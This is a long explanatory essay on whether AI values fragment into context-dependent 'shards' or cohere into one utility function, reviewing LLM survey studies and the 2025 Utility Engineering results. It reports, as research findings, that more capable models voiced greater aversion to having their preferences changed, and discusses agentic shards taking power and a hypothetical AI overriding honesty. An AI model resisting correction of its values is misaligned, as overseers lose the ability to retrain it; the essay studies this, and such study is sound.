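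This works for one agent with gaps in its preferences. Two people would still need a contract, because David would want to stop at anchovy. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether an AI's parts are more like two people who might break their word, or more like considerations that one planner weighs.

In an exchange with Thornley, Wentworth suggested that examples like this work only because they rule out most possible trades, and that the problem would shrink in a larger world with many more trades available. The formal reply's author answered that the results hold for decisions of any size. An agent that is wrong about which trades are coming may do badly, but an agent with complete preferences and the same mistaken beliefs could too. This answer seems right about what rationality requires, but it doesn't settle what training will produce, since a network might learn to fill the gaps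 in its preferences simply because a ranking is easier to use than a plan.

Financial markets offer a rough check. Most economists deny that a real market behaves like any single utility maximiser. If the contract argument applies to markets, somebody could make money by arranging the missing contracts, as Wentworth and Lorell say. But markets have had centuries and strong incentives to close these gaps. If the economists are right, pressure towards a single utility function can exist for a very long time without producing one.

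It would be evidence against the forecast if an AI that could make binding commitments, and knew which choices lay ahead, kept strongly incomplete preferences even though they set back all its aims. The forecast applies less clearly to values that vary with the situation. John and David are both present at the signing, and each always wants the same things. A kindness shard that is inactive whenever the AI talks to an editor can't bargain over what happens in those conversations unless some other part of the AI represents its interests. Pope's reason for giving up a similar view also applies here, since the shards would have to predict which shards each future situation would activate.

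### Ngo's value systematization

In October 2023 Ngo described another way values might unify, "value systematization", in which an agent comes to see its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Ngo, who posts on LessWrong as ricraz, later connected the idea to shard theory in *ricraz's Shortform*, a thread of short notes. In this account, ordinary human moral shards, such as caring about other people's welfare, can combine into something that pursues a broad goal strategically.

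For example, suppose training has rewarded an AI for comforting bereaved users, encouraging nervous beginners and calming angry customers. At first it may have a separate habit for each. As it gets better at finding patterns, it may come to represent all three as ways of making people feel better. It would then have a goal to pursue in situations that training never covered. It might also begin to override older habits that conflict with that goal, such as telling a patient honestly about a bad test result.

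Unlike a takeover or a contract, systematization can leave the AI with an aim that none of the original shards had. An experimenter could look for this in cases where the old habits don't apply and the broader value clearly favors one action.

The same habits usually fit several broader values. Offering comfort, encouragement and calm might be a way of making people feel better, or equally a way of getting good ratings from users. These two values would lead to very different behaviour if users started to reward cruelty to someone else. A forecast that values will become more systematic therefore covers only how they will be organised. To predict which values an AI will have, a forecaster also has to say which generalisation the AI will find simplest.

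People also vary greatly in how far they unify their values. Some philosophers try to derive all of morality from maximizing total welfare. Many others keep their separate principles because of what that theory implies about sacrificing one innocent person to save five. An AI might also keep its values separate if it gave more weight to its existing values than to simplicity. Ngo's forecast would be less plausible if AI systems became much better at finding general principles in science while their values remained as separate as before.

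If more capable models pursued a goal more consistently over time, that would count directly against Sohl-Dickstein's forecast, but those models could still have different goals in different settings. Evidence against the LessWrong argument about strong coherence would have to show that a model's preference rankings agree more across situations as capability grows. Even that evidence would not show whether a contract, a takeover or a broader value had produced the agreement.

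| Forecaster | Date | Expected direction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sohl-Dickstein | 9 March 2023 | Smarter systems are less coherent | More capable AIs undermine their own goals less |
| LessWrong writer on strong coherence | Spring 2023 | Values stay context-dependent as systems scale up | Rankings become almost identical in every context |
| Max H | Spring 2023 | A single goal predicts better than shards at or below human level | Shards still predict better at human level |
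| Maze team member, probably Turner | Spring 2023 | Shards predict better, for GPT-4 and for humans | One fixed objective predicts choices equally well in new situations |
| *Why Not Subagents?* | June 2023 | Subagents fill their preference gaps by contract | Costly gaps persist in an AI that can commit itself |
| Ngo | October 2023 | Narrow values become cases of broader ones | Values stay separate as the AI gets better at generalising |

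## Inconsistent preferences in language models, 2022 to 2024, set against the forecasts

While forecasters argued about where AI values were heading, other researchers gave language models opinion polls and value questionnaires. Most wanted to know whether a model had political leanings or could stand in for human respondents, and many found that its answers changed when they should have stayed the same. The models they tested, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are long out of date, so the results don't describe current systems. But they appeared after the first statements of shard theory in 2022 and before the 2025 finding about scale, so they were an early opportunity to use the theory to predict something about language models.

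### A bias towards the letter A

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 multiple-choice questions from a US census survey to 43 models. One question asked for the respondent's sex, and another asked whether they had given birth in the past year. Americans split almost evenly on the first and mostly answer "no" to the second. But a given model's answers were about equally spread out on both, which suggests that the question had little effect on them.

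The order and labels of the options explained much of this. The researchers shuffled the options, kept the letters in alphabetical order, and measured how far each model's share of A answers departed from chance. Every model had a substantial bias, and it was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer. If a model picks A 90% of the time, it seems to represent a population that is 90% male when "male" is option A and 90% female when "female" is. Averaging over both orders gives an even split. After this correction, the answers of base models, which have learned only to predict text, were close to random.

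A language model's preference for the letter A can be explained without a shard of value. The preference is a shard only in the loosest sense, a learned influence that multiple-choice questions activate, and almost any quirk of a neural network would count as a shard in that sense. Shard theory also holds that shards are mostly about things in the agent's model of the world, and the language model's answer here depended on a label.

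Wentworth's committee model doesn't predict the bias toward A either, but it is compatible with it. When the committee's members disagree about a trade, the committee keeps what it already has, but someone answering a survey has nothing to keep. A committee forced to choose might therefore settle its disagreements by picking A. Making the other option slightly better, like adding a dollar to Thornley's egg, would help distinguish such a disagreement from indifference. The census questions can't be used for this test because they ask about facts, such as sex and health insurance, that don't apply to a language model.

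Later researchers have also found large effects of this kind. According to *GYROval* (2026), they still disagree about whether an option's letter or its position matters more, and telling a model that the options are in random order doesn't remove the bias. Any study of shifting values therefore has to shuffle the options before its results can count for or against shard theory.

### One political test, several answers

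The Political Compass Test asks people how far they agree with 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned", and places them on a left–right scale and a libertarian–authoritarian scale. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues found 12 earlier papers that had given the test to language models. Ten of these used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the test's four answers. Without such a prompt, models often didn't pick one. Of the ten models tested, a version of Mistral 7B gave usable answers most often, to 76% of the statements, while three of the four GPT models never gave one. In a sample of 100 unusable replies, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion, and 63 argued for both sides.

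Forcing a model to choose hides any preference gap, since a model that can't rank two options must still pick one. But the refusals are weak evidence of gaps, because developers may have trained the models to avoid giving political opinions.

Röttger and colleagues then tried ten wordings of the question on GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, keeping the statements the same. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when they asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when they asked for its "view". It contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so on 14. The researchers had set the models to give the same reply to the same prompt every time, so the contradictions came from the wording, not from random variation between runs. But they don't look like evidence of values that depend on the situation, since it is hard to see why "thoughts" and "view" would call for different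 sexual ethics.

Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under every wording. Within that quarter, a change of wording could move a model further than the distance between Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's positions in 2020. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites David Rozado's finding that models' political leanings point in the same direction across a range of tests. A model can therefore have a fairly stable overall leaning and still give unstable answers to particular questions.

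A larger change in format had a more consistent effect. When Röttger and colleagues asked for a clear stance in a blog post, podcast or similar piece, GPT-3.5's majority answer switched from agreement to disagreement on 19 statements, and Mistral's on 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any statement.

A habit of agreeing in multiple-choice tests, or of disagreeing in opinion pieces, would explain this result more simply than a change of values. The answers changed regularly with the type of task, which is consistent with shard theory, but they moved only towards disagreement. If the models' political values had changed, the direction should have depended on what each statement was about. A model that became more libertarian when writing a blog post should both agree more often with libertarian statements and disagree more often with authoritarian ones. Röttger and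 colleagues report that the changes mostly made the models look more right-wing and more libertarian, but when every change is towards disagreement, its political direction depends on how each statement is worded.

### Chess, jokes and C++

*Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing what shard theory is about. The researchers gave an early version of ChatGPT a standard psychological questionnaire that scores people on ten values, including benevolence, tradition and power. The model answered it after short conversations about chess, history, poetry, grammar or jokes. In other tests, the researchers presented the questions as chat messages, a configuration file or computer code, or put a Wikipedia paragraph about a genre of music before each one. They repeated each test with the answers in 50 random orders,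 so a preference for the letter A is unlikely to explain the results.

ChatGPT's scores on all ten values differed significantly between conversation topics and between text formats. Its scores on every value except power also differed significantly depending on which Wikipedia paragraph came before the questions. It scored lower on benevolence when the questions were formatted as C++ code than as chat. On another questionnaire, it scored higher on indulgence after a conversation about jokes than after one about grammar. According to the researchers, many of these changes were larger than the changes psychologists had measured in people over years of development.

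These results fit the general claim that an AI's values vary with the situation. They don't show how regular the variation was, because Kovač and colleagues compared topics and did not check whether different conversations about jokes would shift the values in the same direction.

Kovač and colleagues also described the changes as hard to predict. Shard theory should make them easier to predict by tracing them to what training rewarded in each situation, but nobody had made such a forecast for ChatGPT. After the fact, a shard theorist could say that training had rewarded kindness more in conversation than in programming. If C++ had raised benevolence instead, the theorist could have said that training had rewarded ChatGPT for helping programmers. Without evidence about the training, neither explanation would support the theory much.

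In a larger study, *Stick to your Role!* (2024), Kovač, Portelas and colleagues tested 21 models from six families. They measured how similarly a model ranked the ten values after conversations on different topics, using a correlation that equals 1 if the order never changes and is about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Some models kept nearly the same ranking across topics, with Mixtral 8x7B Instruct scoring 0.84 and Qwen-72B 0.73, but the base version of Llama 2 70B scored only 0.17. Shard theory included no figure for how much values should vary, and it is hard to think of a score in this range that would have counted against it.

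The researchers also told the models to play either 60 characters from Tolkien's books or 50 real people. They checked whether the characters kept their order on each value, for example whether Gandalf remained more benevolent than the same other characters. The best correlation was 0.5, compared with 0.57 for children followed from age 10 to 12 and 0.66 for adults followed from 20 to 28. In a further test on Mixtral with the Tolkien characters, the correlation fell from 0.42 after 3 messages to 0.15 after 43, as the characters drifted towards similar values. Kovač and colleagues suspected that training the model to be an assistant had caused this drift.

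It is also unclear how much the questionnaire reveals about behaviour. In another test, the characters could give a beggar up to ten coins. In the most stable models, characters with higher benevolence scores tended to give more, but even there the correlation was below 0.3. If a conversation about chess changes a model's questionnaire answers, its choices may not change in the same way.

### Where the models were consistent

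Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, found more consistency than earlier researchers had. They wrote about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics with GPT-4's help, and compared language models' answers with those of 165 people. Their inconsistency score is 0 when answers never change and at most about 0.46 when a question has two possible answers. On related questions about the same topic, people averaged 0.29 and the chat version of Llama 3 70B averaged 0.19. Models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent as people, or more so, on both related questions and rewordings. They were also fairly consistent across four languages, and between multiple-choice and open-ended answers.

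Consistency varied by topic. Llama 3's inconsistency score was 0 on women's rights but about 0.4 on euthanasia, close to the maximum. People were also much less consistent about euthanasia. Some of this inconsistency may not be real, since a person can think euthanasia is wrong but still want it to be legal.

The base version of Llama 3 was more consistent than the chat version, with an average of 0.12, and varied less from topic to topic. This difference might support shard theory, because the chat version's answers had become more uneven after further training that rewarded some responses over others. However, Moore and colleagues could not examine the data from that training, so they couldn't check whether it explained why euthanasia and women's rights came out so differently.

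Another possible explanation is that the base model had no firm opinions. Moore and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gave to each answer, so a model that put about 50% on "yes" every time would seem almost perfectly consistent. Base models behaved roughly this way on the census questions after the correction for order. A lack of firm opinions could also explain why Kovač and colleagues found the opposite in 2024, with every fine-tuned model more stable than its base version when it was not playing a character. They compared rankings, and if a model is close to 50% on everything, tiny differences can reorder its values and make it look unstable.

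Moore and colleagues' results are evidence against the view that language models answer value questions at random. They are less of a problem for shard theory, because rewording or translating a question changes the situation much less than a new task does. Even a system made of shards should usually give the same answer to both versions of the question.

They also tried to steer the models by adding the name of a value, such as "universalism", to the prompt. Naming the relevant value influenced the answers no more than naming an unrelated one did. When Kovač and colleagues told GPT-3.5 in 2023 that it was a person who cared especially about certain values, its scores for those values rose well above the others, by as much as 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. The teams tested different models, but the contrast suggests that describing a character affects a model's values more than naming a value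 does.

### Little clear evidence of cycles

A cycle in a language model's choices would have been the strongest evidence against Wentworth's committee model, whose veto rule forbids cycles. Early evidence of such cycles was thin. In *A Pilot Evaluation of ChatGPT and DALL-E 2 on Decision Making* (2023), ChatGPT fails a test of transitivity, but the test gave it a user's ranking of three bets and asked which of two the user would prefer. Its error was therefore in reasoning about someone else's preferences.

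*Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) tests ten Llama models from the period for two kinds of transitivity. The first requires that a model's majority choices never form a cycle. The second requires each choice to come from a transitive ranking, but lets the ranking change between choices. Most of the evidence against transitivity came from Llama 3 8B Instruct, the only model to violate both kinds. The second kind fitted most of the models better than the first. That result is closer to Sotala's random draw among competing parts than to a committee whose members all have vetoes.

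The rate of cycles also depends on what the model is choosing between. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had a cycle rate of 4.7% when it judged which of several long answers to a question was best. Two newer models, Llama-4 and Gemini-2.5, had rates of 12.2% and 15.3%. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o had no cycles in choices involving risk.

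The cycles that Chawla and colleagues later found with the wording and order held fixed are evidence against the committee model. But some of their other results make it harder to attribute such inconsistencies to conflicting values. They also asked models which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. Their method needed the equivalent of about four and a half rankings to describe the answers of Qwen 2.5 14B, another model from 2024. Half-lives are a matter of fact, so gaps in a model's knowledge can probably produce the same pattern as conflicting values.

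### The rival explanations

The view that a language model performs many characters predicted shifting values at about the same time as shard theory did. Röttger and colleagues trace this view to the essay *Simulators*, which the pseudonymous writer Janus posted on LessWrong in September 2022, between the first shard theory posts in July and CHAI's summary in October. Kovač and colleagues adopted a broader version in 2023. They preferred the term "perspectives", because a log file or a piece of code has a typical style and outlook but isn't a character. On their view, C++ might lower the benevolence a model expresses because people rarely express much benevolence in code.

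A strict version of this view, in which the model has no identity of its own, does not easily explain why the Tolkien characters' values became more alike as the conversation went on. Röttger and colleagues took a middle position after finding that models gave the same opinion on some statements however they were asked, but seemed to draw from a range of opinions on others.

The view that models copy human biases made more specific predictions, and most of them failed. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023), Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues tested this view on nine models with 2,578 pairs of survey questions. Some pairs differed in ways known to sway people, who tend, for example, to favour options near the top of a list in written surveys and to agree with whatever statement is put to them. Other pairs differed only in typos or scrambled letters, which don't affect people's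 answers. No model reproduced all five human biases in the test, and the typos and scrambled letters significantly changed every model's answers. Where the comparison was possible, models trained on human ratings tended to react less than their base versions to the changes that sway people, and more to the typos.

The models may also have been unreliable simply because they were weak. This would explain why the letter bias was strongest in small models and why Moore and colleagues found large ones fairly consistent. But Tjuatja and colleagues found no steady trend with size, and Kovač and colleagues drew no strong conclusion about size in 2024, because the Llama 2 models were mostly unstable at every size.

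| View | What it led people to expect | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shard theory | Values shift with the type of situation | Value scores change after different conversations | None clear, since it set no minimum amount of change |
| Fixed committee with vetoes | The same aims everywhere, and no cycles | Few violations of transitivity in most Llama models | Cycles with wording and order held fixed |
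| Many characters | Values follow the role or style of text | Instructions to be a certain kind of person have large effects | Different characters drift towards the same values |
| Copied human biases | Answers shift where people's do | Models and people are both inconsistent about euthanasia | Typos affect models but not people |
| Weak models are unreliable | Erratic answers, especially from small models | The letter bias is strongest in small models | No steady trend with size in some studies |

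Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, raised a more basic problem in a comment on shard theory. Neural networks often learn to do different things in different contexts, so Roger doubted that a set of shards would lead to different predictions than a single network that judges plans. Roger expected the part of the Go-playing program AlphaGo that evaluates positions to be very context-dependent too. If that is right, the mere fact that ChatGPT's values changed after a conversation about jokes is little evidence for shard theory, because anyone who knew ChatGPT was a neural network could have expected it.

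### Claims made at the time

Pope counted the general result as a success for shard theory in an AXRP interview released in June 2023, a month before Kovač and colleagues' first study. He also said that GPT models arguably had broader values than humans, because with the right prompt they could act on almost any value. The many-characters view implies much the same.

There is no sign that Pope, Turner, Wentworth or Sotala claimed any of these studies as a successful prediction. The studies also seem to have been designed without the theory in mind. Neither Moore and colleagues nor Kovač and colleagues mention shard theory or subagent models in their reviews of earlier work, although Kovač and colleagues discuss several versions of the view that models play characters. One advantage of this independence is that nobody designed the tests to favour shard theory, but nobody designed them to distinguish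 shards from characters either.

The theory's forecast for this period was therefore correct but general. Its claim that values depend on context predated the studies, but it did not predict which values would strengthen or weaken after a conversation about chess, or in C++. Turner could be more specific about the maze because the team knew the network's training history. For most of these language models, the developers had not published the data from the later stages of training, so outsiders could not have made a similar forecast.

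Pope had also informally tested successive OpenAI models by describing a button that would make them hate humans and arguing, circularly, that they should press it because doing so would be a good idea if they hated humans. The earliest model agreed when Pope described the button favourably, and the next agreed only after some rewording. A third refused but gave the wrong reason, while GPT-4 refused and identified the flaw in the argument. Pope published no scores, but the results suggested that newer models were harder to sway by rephrasing a question.

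Röttger and colleagues also thought it plausible in February 2024 that more thorough alignment training would make future models more stable, and Moore and colleagues suggested that year that the problem might already be partly under control in larger models. Both groups mainly meant stability under changes of wording and format. A model could become more stable in that way and still have different values when writing code than when telling jokes.

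## The 2025 finding that coherence rises with scale, and the replies open to these views

In February 2025, researchers at the Center for AI Safety, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of California, Berkeley reported in *Utility Engineering* that language models' preferences become more coherent as the models become more capable. By coherence they mainly meant that a model's answers to one long list of questions were decisive, contained few cycles and fitted a single utility function. The finding challenged the view of a mind as a collection of parts with different aims, but shard theorists and subagent theorists had several possible replies, some of them already on record.

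### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

The outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The researchers presented two outcomes at a time as observations about the state of the world, asked the model which implied state it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question ten times with the outcomes in each order and used the split among the 20 answers to measure how strongly the model favoured one outcome. Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so they used an algorithm to pick about 9,000, concentrating on outcomes that seemed close in value or had rarely been compared. They then tested the fitted utilities on other pairs drawn at random.

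The order of the options sometimes decided the answer. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose the money when the sum was raised to $10,000 and the car when it was lowered to $1,000. The researchers concluded that models express indifference by always picking the same letter, and averaging over both orders turned such answers into an even split. They report that utility functions fitted the answers much better after this averaging.

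A preference gap would look the same as indifference. Suppose a committee has two members, one who values the car at $2,000 and one who values it at $8,000. Both prefer the car to $1,000 and $10,000 to the car, but they disagree about $3,000. If someone adds $100 to the $3,000, an indifferent model should take the money, whereas the committee would require more than $5,000 extra. The example goes from $3,000 to $10,000 without testing amounts in between, so it fits both indifference and a preference gap.

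The study therefore measured completeness only indirectly, by how decisive the models were. GPT-4o's average confidence was 90.3%, where 50% would mean an even split on every pair. At most about a fifth of its pairs could have been exact ties, since a larger share would have pulled the average below 90.3% even if the model had been certain about all the others. The same limit applies to gaps if the model responds to them by always picking the same letter.

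### The Thurstonian model

To turn the answers into utilities, the researchers used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats an outcome's utility as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and assumes that the chooser takes whichever outcome gets the higher draw. The difference between two independent draws also follows a bell curve, so the chance of choosing x over y is

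P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the chance is Φ(1/√2), or about 76%. A difference of 2 raises it to 92%. If the difference stays at 1 but both variances rise to 4, it falls to 64%.

Under the fitted model, the outcome with the higher mean always has a better than even chance of winning, so majority choices can never form a cycle. The study's accuracy score measures only how often the fitted model predicts the winner on new pairs, which depends on the means alone. A score of 92% means that one ranking of the outcomes correctly predicts 92% of the AI's majority choices on those pairs.

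The variances include whatever the ranking leaves out, such as any effect of context. Suppose a model valued a kayak at 2 in half of its situations and at 0 in the rest. If the questions mixed these situations evenly, the kayak would have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, so its value would look noisy. The value would look stable if every question came from the same situation.

### What rose with scale

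The researchers measured scale by a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, rather than by its number of parameters. The correlations with that score were large.

| Measure | Correlation with exam score |
|---|---|
| Average confidence in a choice | 0.87 |
| Rate of cycles (on a logarithmic scale) | −0.79 |
| Accuracy of the fitted utilities on new pairs | 0.76 |
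| Error in valuing gambles with stated odds | −0.87 |
| Error in valuing gambles with unstated odds | −0.68 |
| Share of open-ended answers with the highest utility | 0.87 |
| Differences in utilities between similarly capable models | −0.98 |

The fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's choices on new pairs, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. *Utility Engineering* reports a cycle rate below 1% for the largest models, though its logarithmic figure for GPT-4o, one of the most capable, converts to about 2.5%.

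The gambles tested whether a model valued an uncertain prospect at its expected utility. Sometimes the model had to supply the odds itself. For example, its utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should roughly equal the average of its utilities for each possible candidate winning, weighted by the odds it gives them. In the open-ended questions, the researchers asked, for example, which painting a model would save from a museum fire, and checked whether it named the one with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time.

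These trends may reflect better comprehension rather than more unified values. A weak model that misreads half the outcomes will give noisy answers, even if it has the same values as a stronger one. A reader on LessWrong suggested that models might have the assistant's preferences from the start, and that the questions measured those preferences better in larger models. If so, the finding would be weak evidence on whether values unify as systems grow more capable, which is what the 2023 forecasts were about. The 23 models also came from several developers and differed in their training data and methods, so the correlations cannot isolate the effect of size.

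### What the researchers changed and what they kept fixed

The researchers checked whether two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, kept the same utilities when the presentation changed. They

- translated the questions into six other languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Korean;
- altered the capitalisation, punctuation and spacing, and added typos;
- reworded the question, for example as "Which of these choices would you select?";
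- relabelled the options as Red and Blue, 1 and 2, or X and Y;
- put a log of software engineering work before the question.

The utilities correlated strongly across all these versions. The software test, which came closest to a change of task, put the question after a log describing a bug and the model's attempt to fix it. The utilities of seven sampled outcomes changed little as the log grew longer. But when the question came, the model had finished coding and was answering a survey. The researchers never asked it to make the same choices as part of another job, such as writing an article or allocating a charity's budget.

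The stability after a coding log still counts mildly against shard theory, because Kovač and colleagues found in 2023 that a conversation about chess or jokes was enough to change ChatGPT's value scores. However, the list is so varied that the correlation could stay high even if the model reversed its preferences on the closer questions, since almost any set of values ranks a kayak above an asteroid strike.

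Giving a model a role had a much larger effect. When the researchers told a model it was Bernie Sanders, its utilities correlated at 0.98 with the ones it had as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with the ones it had as Donald Trump. This is what one would expect if a language model can play many characters. It also fits shard theory, but doesn't specifically support it.

### Perhaps the agentic shards have won

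A shard theorist could reply that coherence was always going to rise. That expectation was on record well before 2025. Thesis 5 on Chan's December 2022 list is that agentic shards will seize power, and Turner's "values handshake" dates from October 2022.

But both described changes within a single system, not differences between smaller and larger models. They also assumed the system could choose its own situations or change its own values, which the tested models mostly couldn't do during training.

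Shard theorists who make this reply also have to give up some of the theory's other claims. If agentic shards already control models like GPT-4o, those models' values should vary little between situations, and shard theorists can no longer count the models' context dependence as a successful forecast. The reply would be hard for Pope to use, because Pope told AXRP in 2023 that no useful future system would optimise for roughly the same thing in every context.

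The LessWrong discussion *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* shows how unclear the theory's position is. The person who started it thought it was time to re-evaluate the theory because models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They had once criticised shard theory by arguing that an agentic shard would eventually take control, but then noticed that this was one of Chan's nine theses. They were unsure whether the theory described only an intermediate stage or would still hold after the takeover.

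According to one answer in the thread, shard theory describes current language models fairly well, and it fits animals better than it fits adult humans. On this view, it will stop describing AI systems well once they become intelligent and reflective enough to change how they work. They might then maximise one goal, or a group of goals that had won a complicated competition. The answer gives no level of ability at which this should happen, so a coherent model can be counted as past the threshold and an incoherent one as short of it.

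The thread does not discuss the 2025 result, and reflection explains it poorly. The models had to reply with a single letter, so they could not reason in writing, yet the more capable ones still had fewer preference cycles. Reflection would explain a later model's coherence much better if that model became coherent only when it had time to think.

*Utility Engineering* also found that more capable models had increasingly similar utilities, even when different companies had built them. This may be harder for shard theory to explain than the rise in coherence. Under Thesis 6, values depend heavily on the path that training takes, so we would expect models with different training histories to differ. The researchers suspected that the models converged because they had learned from much of the same text. If so, a shard theorist could reply that the histories were similar after all, but would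 then have to put more weight on the shared text and less on the rewards each company chose.

### The questions never left the survey

Another reply is that the result is correct but doesn't conflict with shard theory. As the novelist example showed, researchers who ask all their questions in one setting can find high coherence even if the model's ranking reverses in another.

Only part of this reply was on record before the paper came out. Pope and Turner had said since 2022 that a shard's influence varies with the situation, but neither they nor the subagent theorists appear to have warned that a long questionnaire would make a model look coherent. Sotala and others raised that objection after publication. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Sotala argued that the answers show what a model says when asked these questions with nothing else in its prompt, but not necessarily what it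 would do in a different role or after a long discussion with a user. Sotala mentioned a version of Claude that was known for quickly adopting whatever views it thought the user held.

Mantas Mazeika, the paper's first author, answered that different characters did have different values, as expected, but that the default assistant's values were stable across the rewordings and the software logs. He agreed that models might adjust their values during a conversation. In reply to another reader, he also accepted that the models don't have a single utility function. He said that some of their trade-offs between lives had moved much closer to equality when they were allowed to reason first.

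That reader had rerun part of the study, which had found that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers inferred this rate by fitting a curve for each country, U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the number of people saved, and calculating which numbers had equal utility. They never asked about the trade directly. If a is 1 for both countries and b is 2.3 higher for Japan, one Japanese life is worth e^2.3, or about ten, American lives. If a change of wording halves the difference in b, the ratio falls to about three. A modest change in utility can therefore greatly change the exchange rate without changing how the countries rank.

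The reader suspected that the models were judging which piece of news would be more welcome rather than choosing who should live. The reader therefore specified in each option that the people in the other option would die. With this wording, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and religions. The reader concluded that the utilities were coherent within one framing, and perhaps ranked some things the same way across framings, but that their sizes were not stable.

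Mazeika replied that the new wording described different states of the world, so the utilities didn't have to match. This is reasonable, since an agent may well care whether anyone dies. But if adding one sentence creates a different set of outcomes, utilities measured in a survey are weak evidence of what a model would do when advising a hospital, where the prompt would contain pages of other information.

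The reply commits its supporters to predicting that a model's ranking will change when its task changes, which experimenters began to test in 2026. If the ranking stays the same, supporters can no longer say that nobody has tested the right conditions. The prediction is still vague until they name the tasks and the direction of the changes.

### One ranking need not mean one goal

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #48* took the finding to mean that language models systematically rank outcomes and optimise for values they have learned. Some readers on LessWrong thought this went too far. One argued that the study had shown only that models give consistent answers to simple questions, which is necessary for maximising a utility function but not sufficient. Before accepting that models maximise utility, the reader wanted to see a model act consistently in varied settings where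 its actions had at least slightly real consequences.

Mazeika cited the open-ended questions and argued that what a language model says is effectively what it does. But the question about the painting in the fire was hypothetical, and it didn't read like a message from someone in an emergency. At best, the result shows that two ways of asking a model for its preference tend to get the same answer.

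The researchers also trained linear probes on three Llama models. Each probe predicted an outcome's utility from a weighted sum of the internal activity that the outcome produced in the model. The probes did little better than chance on the smallest model, but on the largest, with 70 billion parameters, they were nearly as accurate as the utilities fitted directly to the model's choices.

This is better evidence of a unified value system than the choices alone, but a collection of shards would pass the test too. Suppose a network computes separate scores for honesty and kindness, and a probe can read each as a weighted sum of the network's activity. Then 0.8 times the honesty score plus 0.2 times the kindness score is also a weighted sum of that activity, so a probe can read it even if the network never represents the total. A more revealing test would be to train a probe on choices made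 in one task and use it to predict choices in another. If the weights of the two scores changed with the task, the probe should be less accurate on the second task.

Decisive choices don't rule out competing parts either. If two intentions in Sotala's robot compete until one wins three draws in a row, an intention with 71% of the votes will succeed 90% of the time. The robot would look almost as decisive as GPT-4o, even though 29% of the votes opposed its usual choice.

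Subagent and shard theorists had recognized before 2025 that a model can predict a system's behavior without describing its internal structure. Wentworth conceded in 2021 that the committee argument implies very little about internal architecture, and the maze team accepted in 2023 that a clever utility function might predict the mouse well. This limit applies equally to their own models, so a committee model that fits a network's preference gaps doesn't show that the network contains a committee.

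Giving this reply also means retreating from a claim by a member of the maze team that shards predicted GPT-4's behaviour better than a single goal did. In *Utility Engineering*, a single ranking predicted 92% of GPT-4o's choices on new pairs, and no shard theorist appears to have published a model that does better on the same questions.

### Perhaps the subagents have struck a bargain

Wentworth and Lorell have the clearest claim to having predicted the result. In June 2023, *Why Not Subagents?* argued that the members of a committee would sign contracts to fill the gaps in their preferences that left them worse off, and would come to act like one utility maximiser. Such contracts should produce roughly what was found in 2025, with choices becoming more decisive and better fitting a single utility function.

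Two committee members with unrelated rankings would disagree on half of all pairs, and with three members there would be some disagreement on three quarters. If each member kept a veto, the committee would leave all these pairs undecided. At most about a fifth of GPT-4o's pairs were exact ties, so if GPT-4o is a committee whose deadlocks appear as ties, its members must either agree about most things or have made a bargain.

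However, contracts can't explain the fall in cycles, because the original committee never has cycles, even without a contract. If small models are committees, their cycles must come from noise or misunderstanding. A fall in noise could also explain most of the rise in decisiveness, leaving little for contracts to explain.

*Why Not Subagents?* also did not say that larger models would make better bargains. Nobody seems to have argued this before the result was known, though one could argue that larger models are better at foreseeing the choices ahead, which subagents need to know before they can agree on terms. A model also doesn't negotiate an agreement while answering one-letter questions, so gradient descent would have to have shaped its preferences as if its subagents had already reached one. The essay allows for this possibility but does not show that ordinary training produces such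 preferences.

A completed bargain would also leave no context-dependent values. If the bargain gave honesty a weight of 0.6 and kindness a weight of 0.4, a model should use those weights with both the editor and the beginner, unless the terms made the weights depend on the reader. Someone who uses this reply therefore has to expect the high coherence found in the survey to extend to other tasks.

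### Ngo's coalitions

Ngo has explored a way for parts to cooperate without becoming a single maximiser. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo revisits an earlier argument that AI goals will become increasingly systematic until an AI maximises one narrow thing. Ngo suggests that humans might prevent this, or that AIs might do so themselves, since an agent usually has reason to protect the goals it already has.

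One result in *Utility Engineering* fits the second reason. The researchers asked models about futures in which their preferences between two outcomes had reversed. More capable models were more averse to large reversals, with a correlation of −0.64 between exam score and the study's measure of willingness to change. But these were survey answers, and the researchers did not claim that the models would resist retraining.

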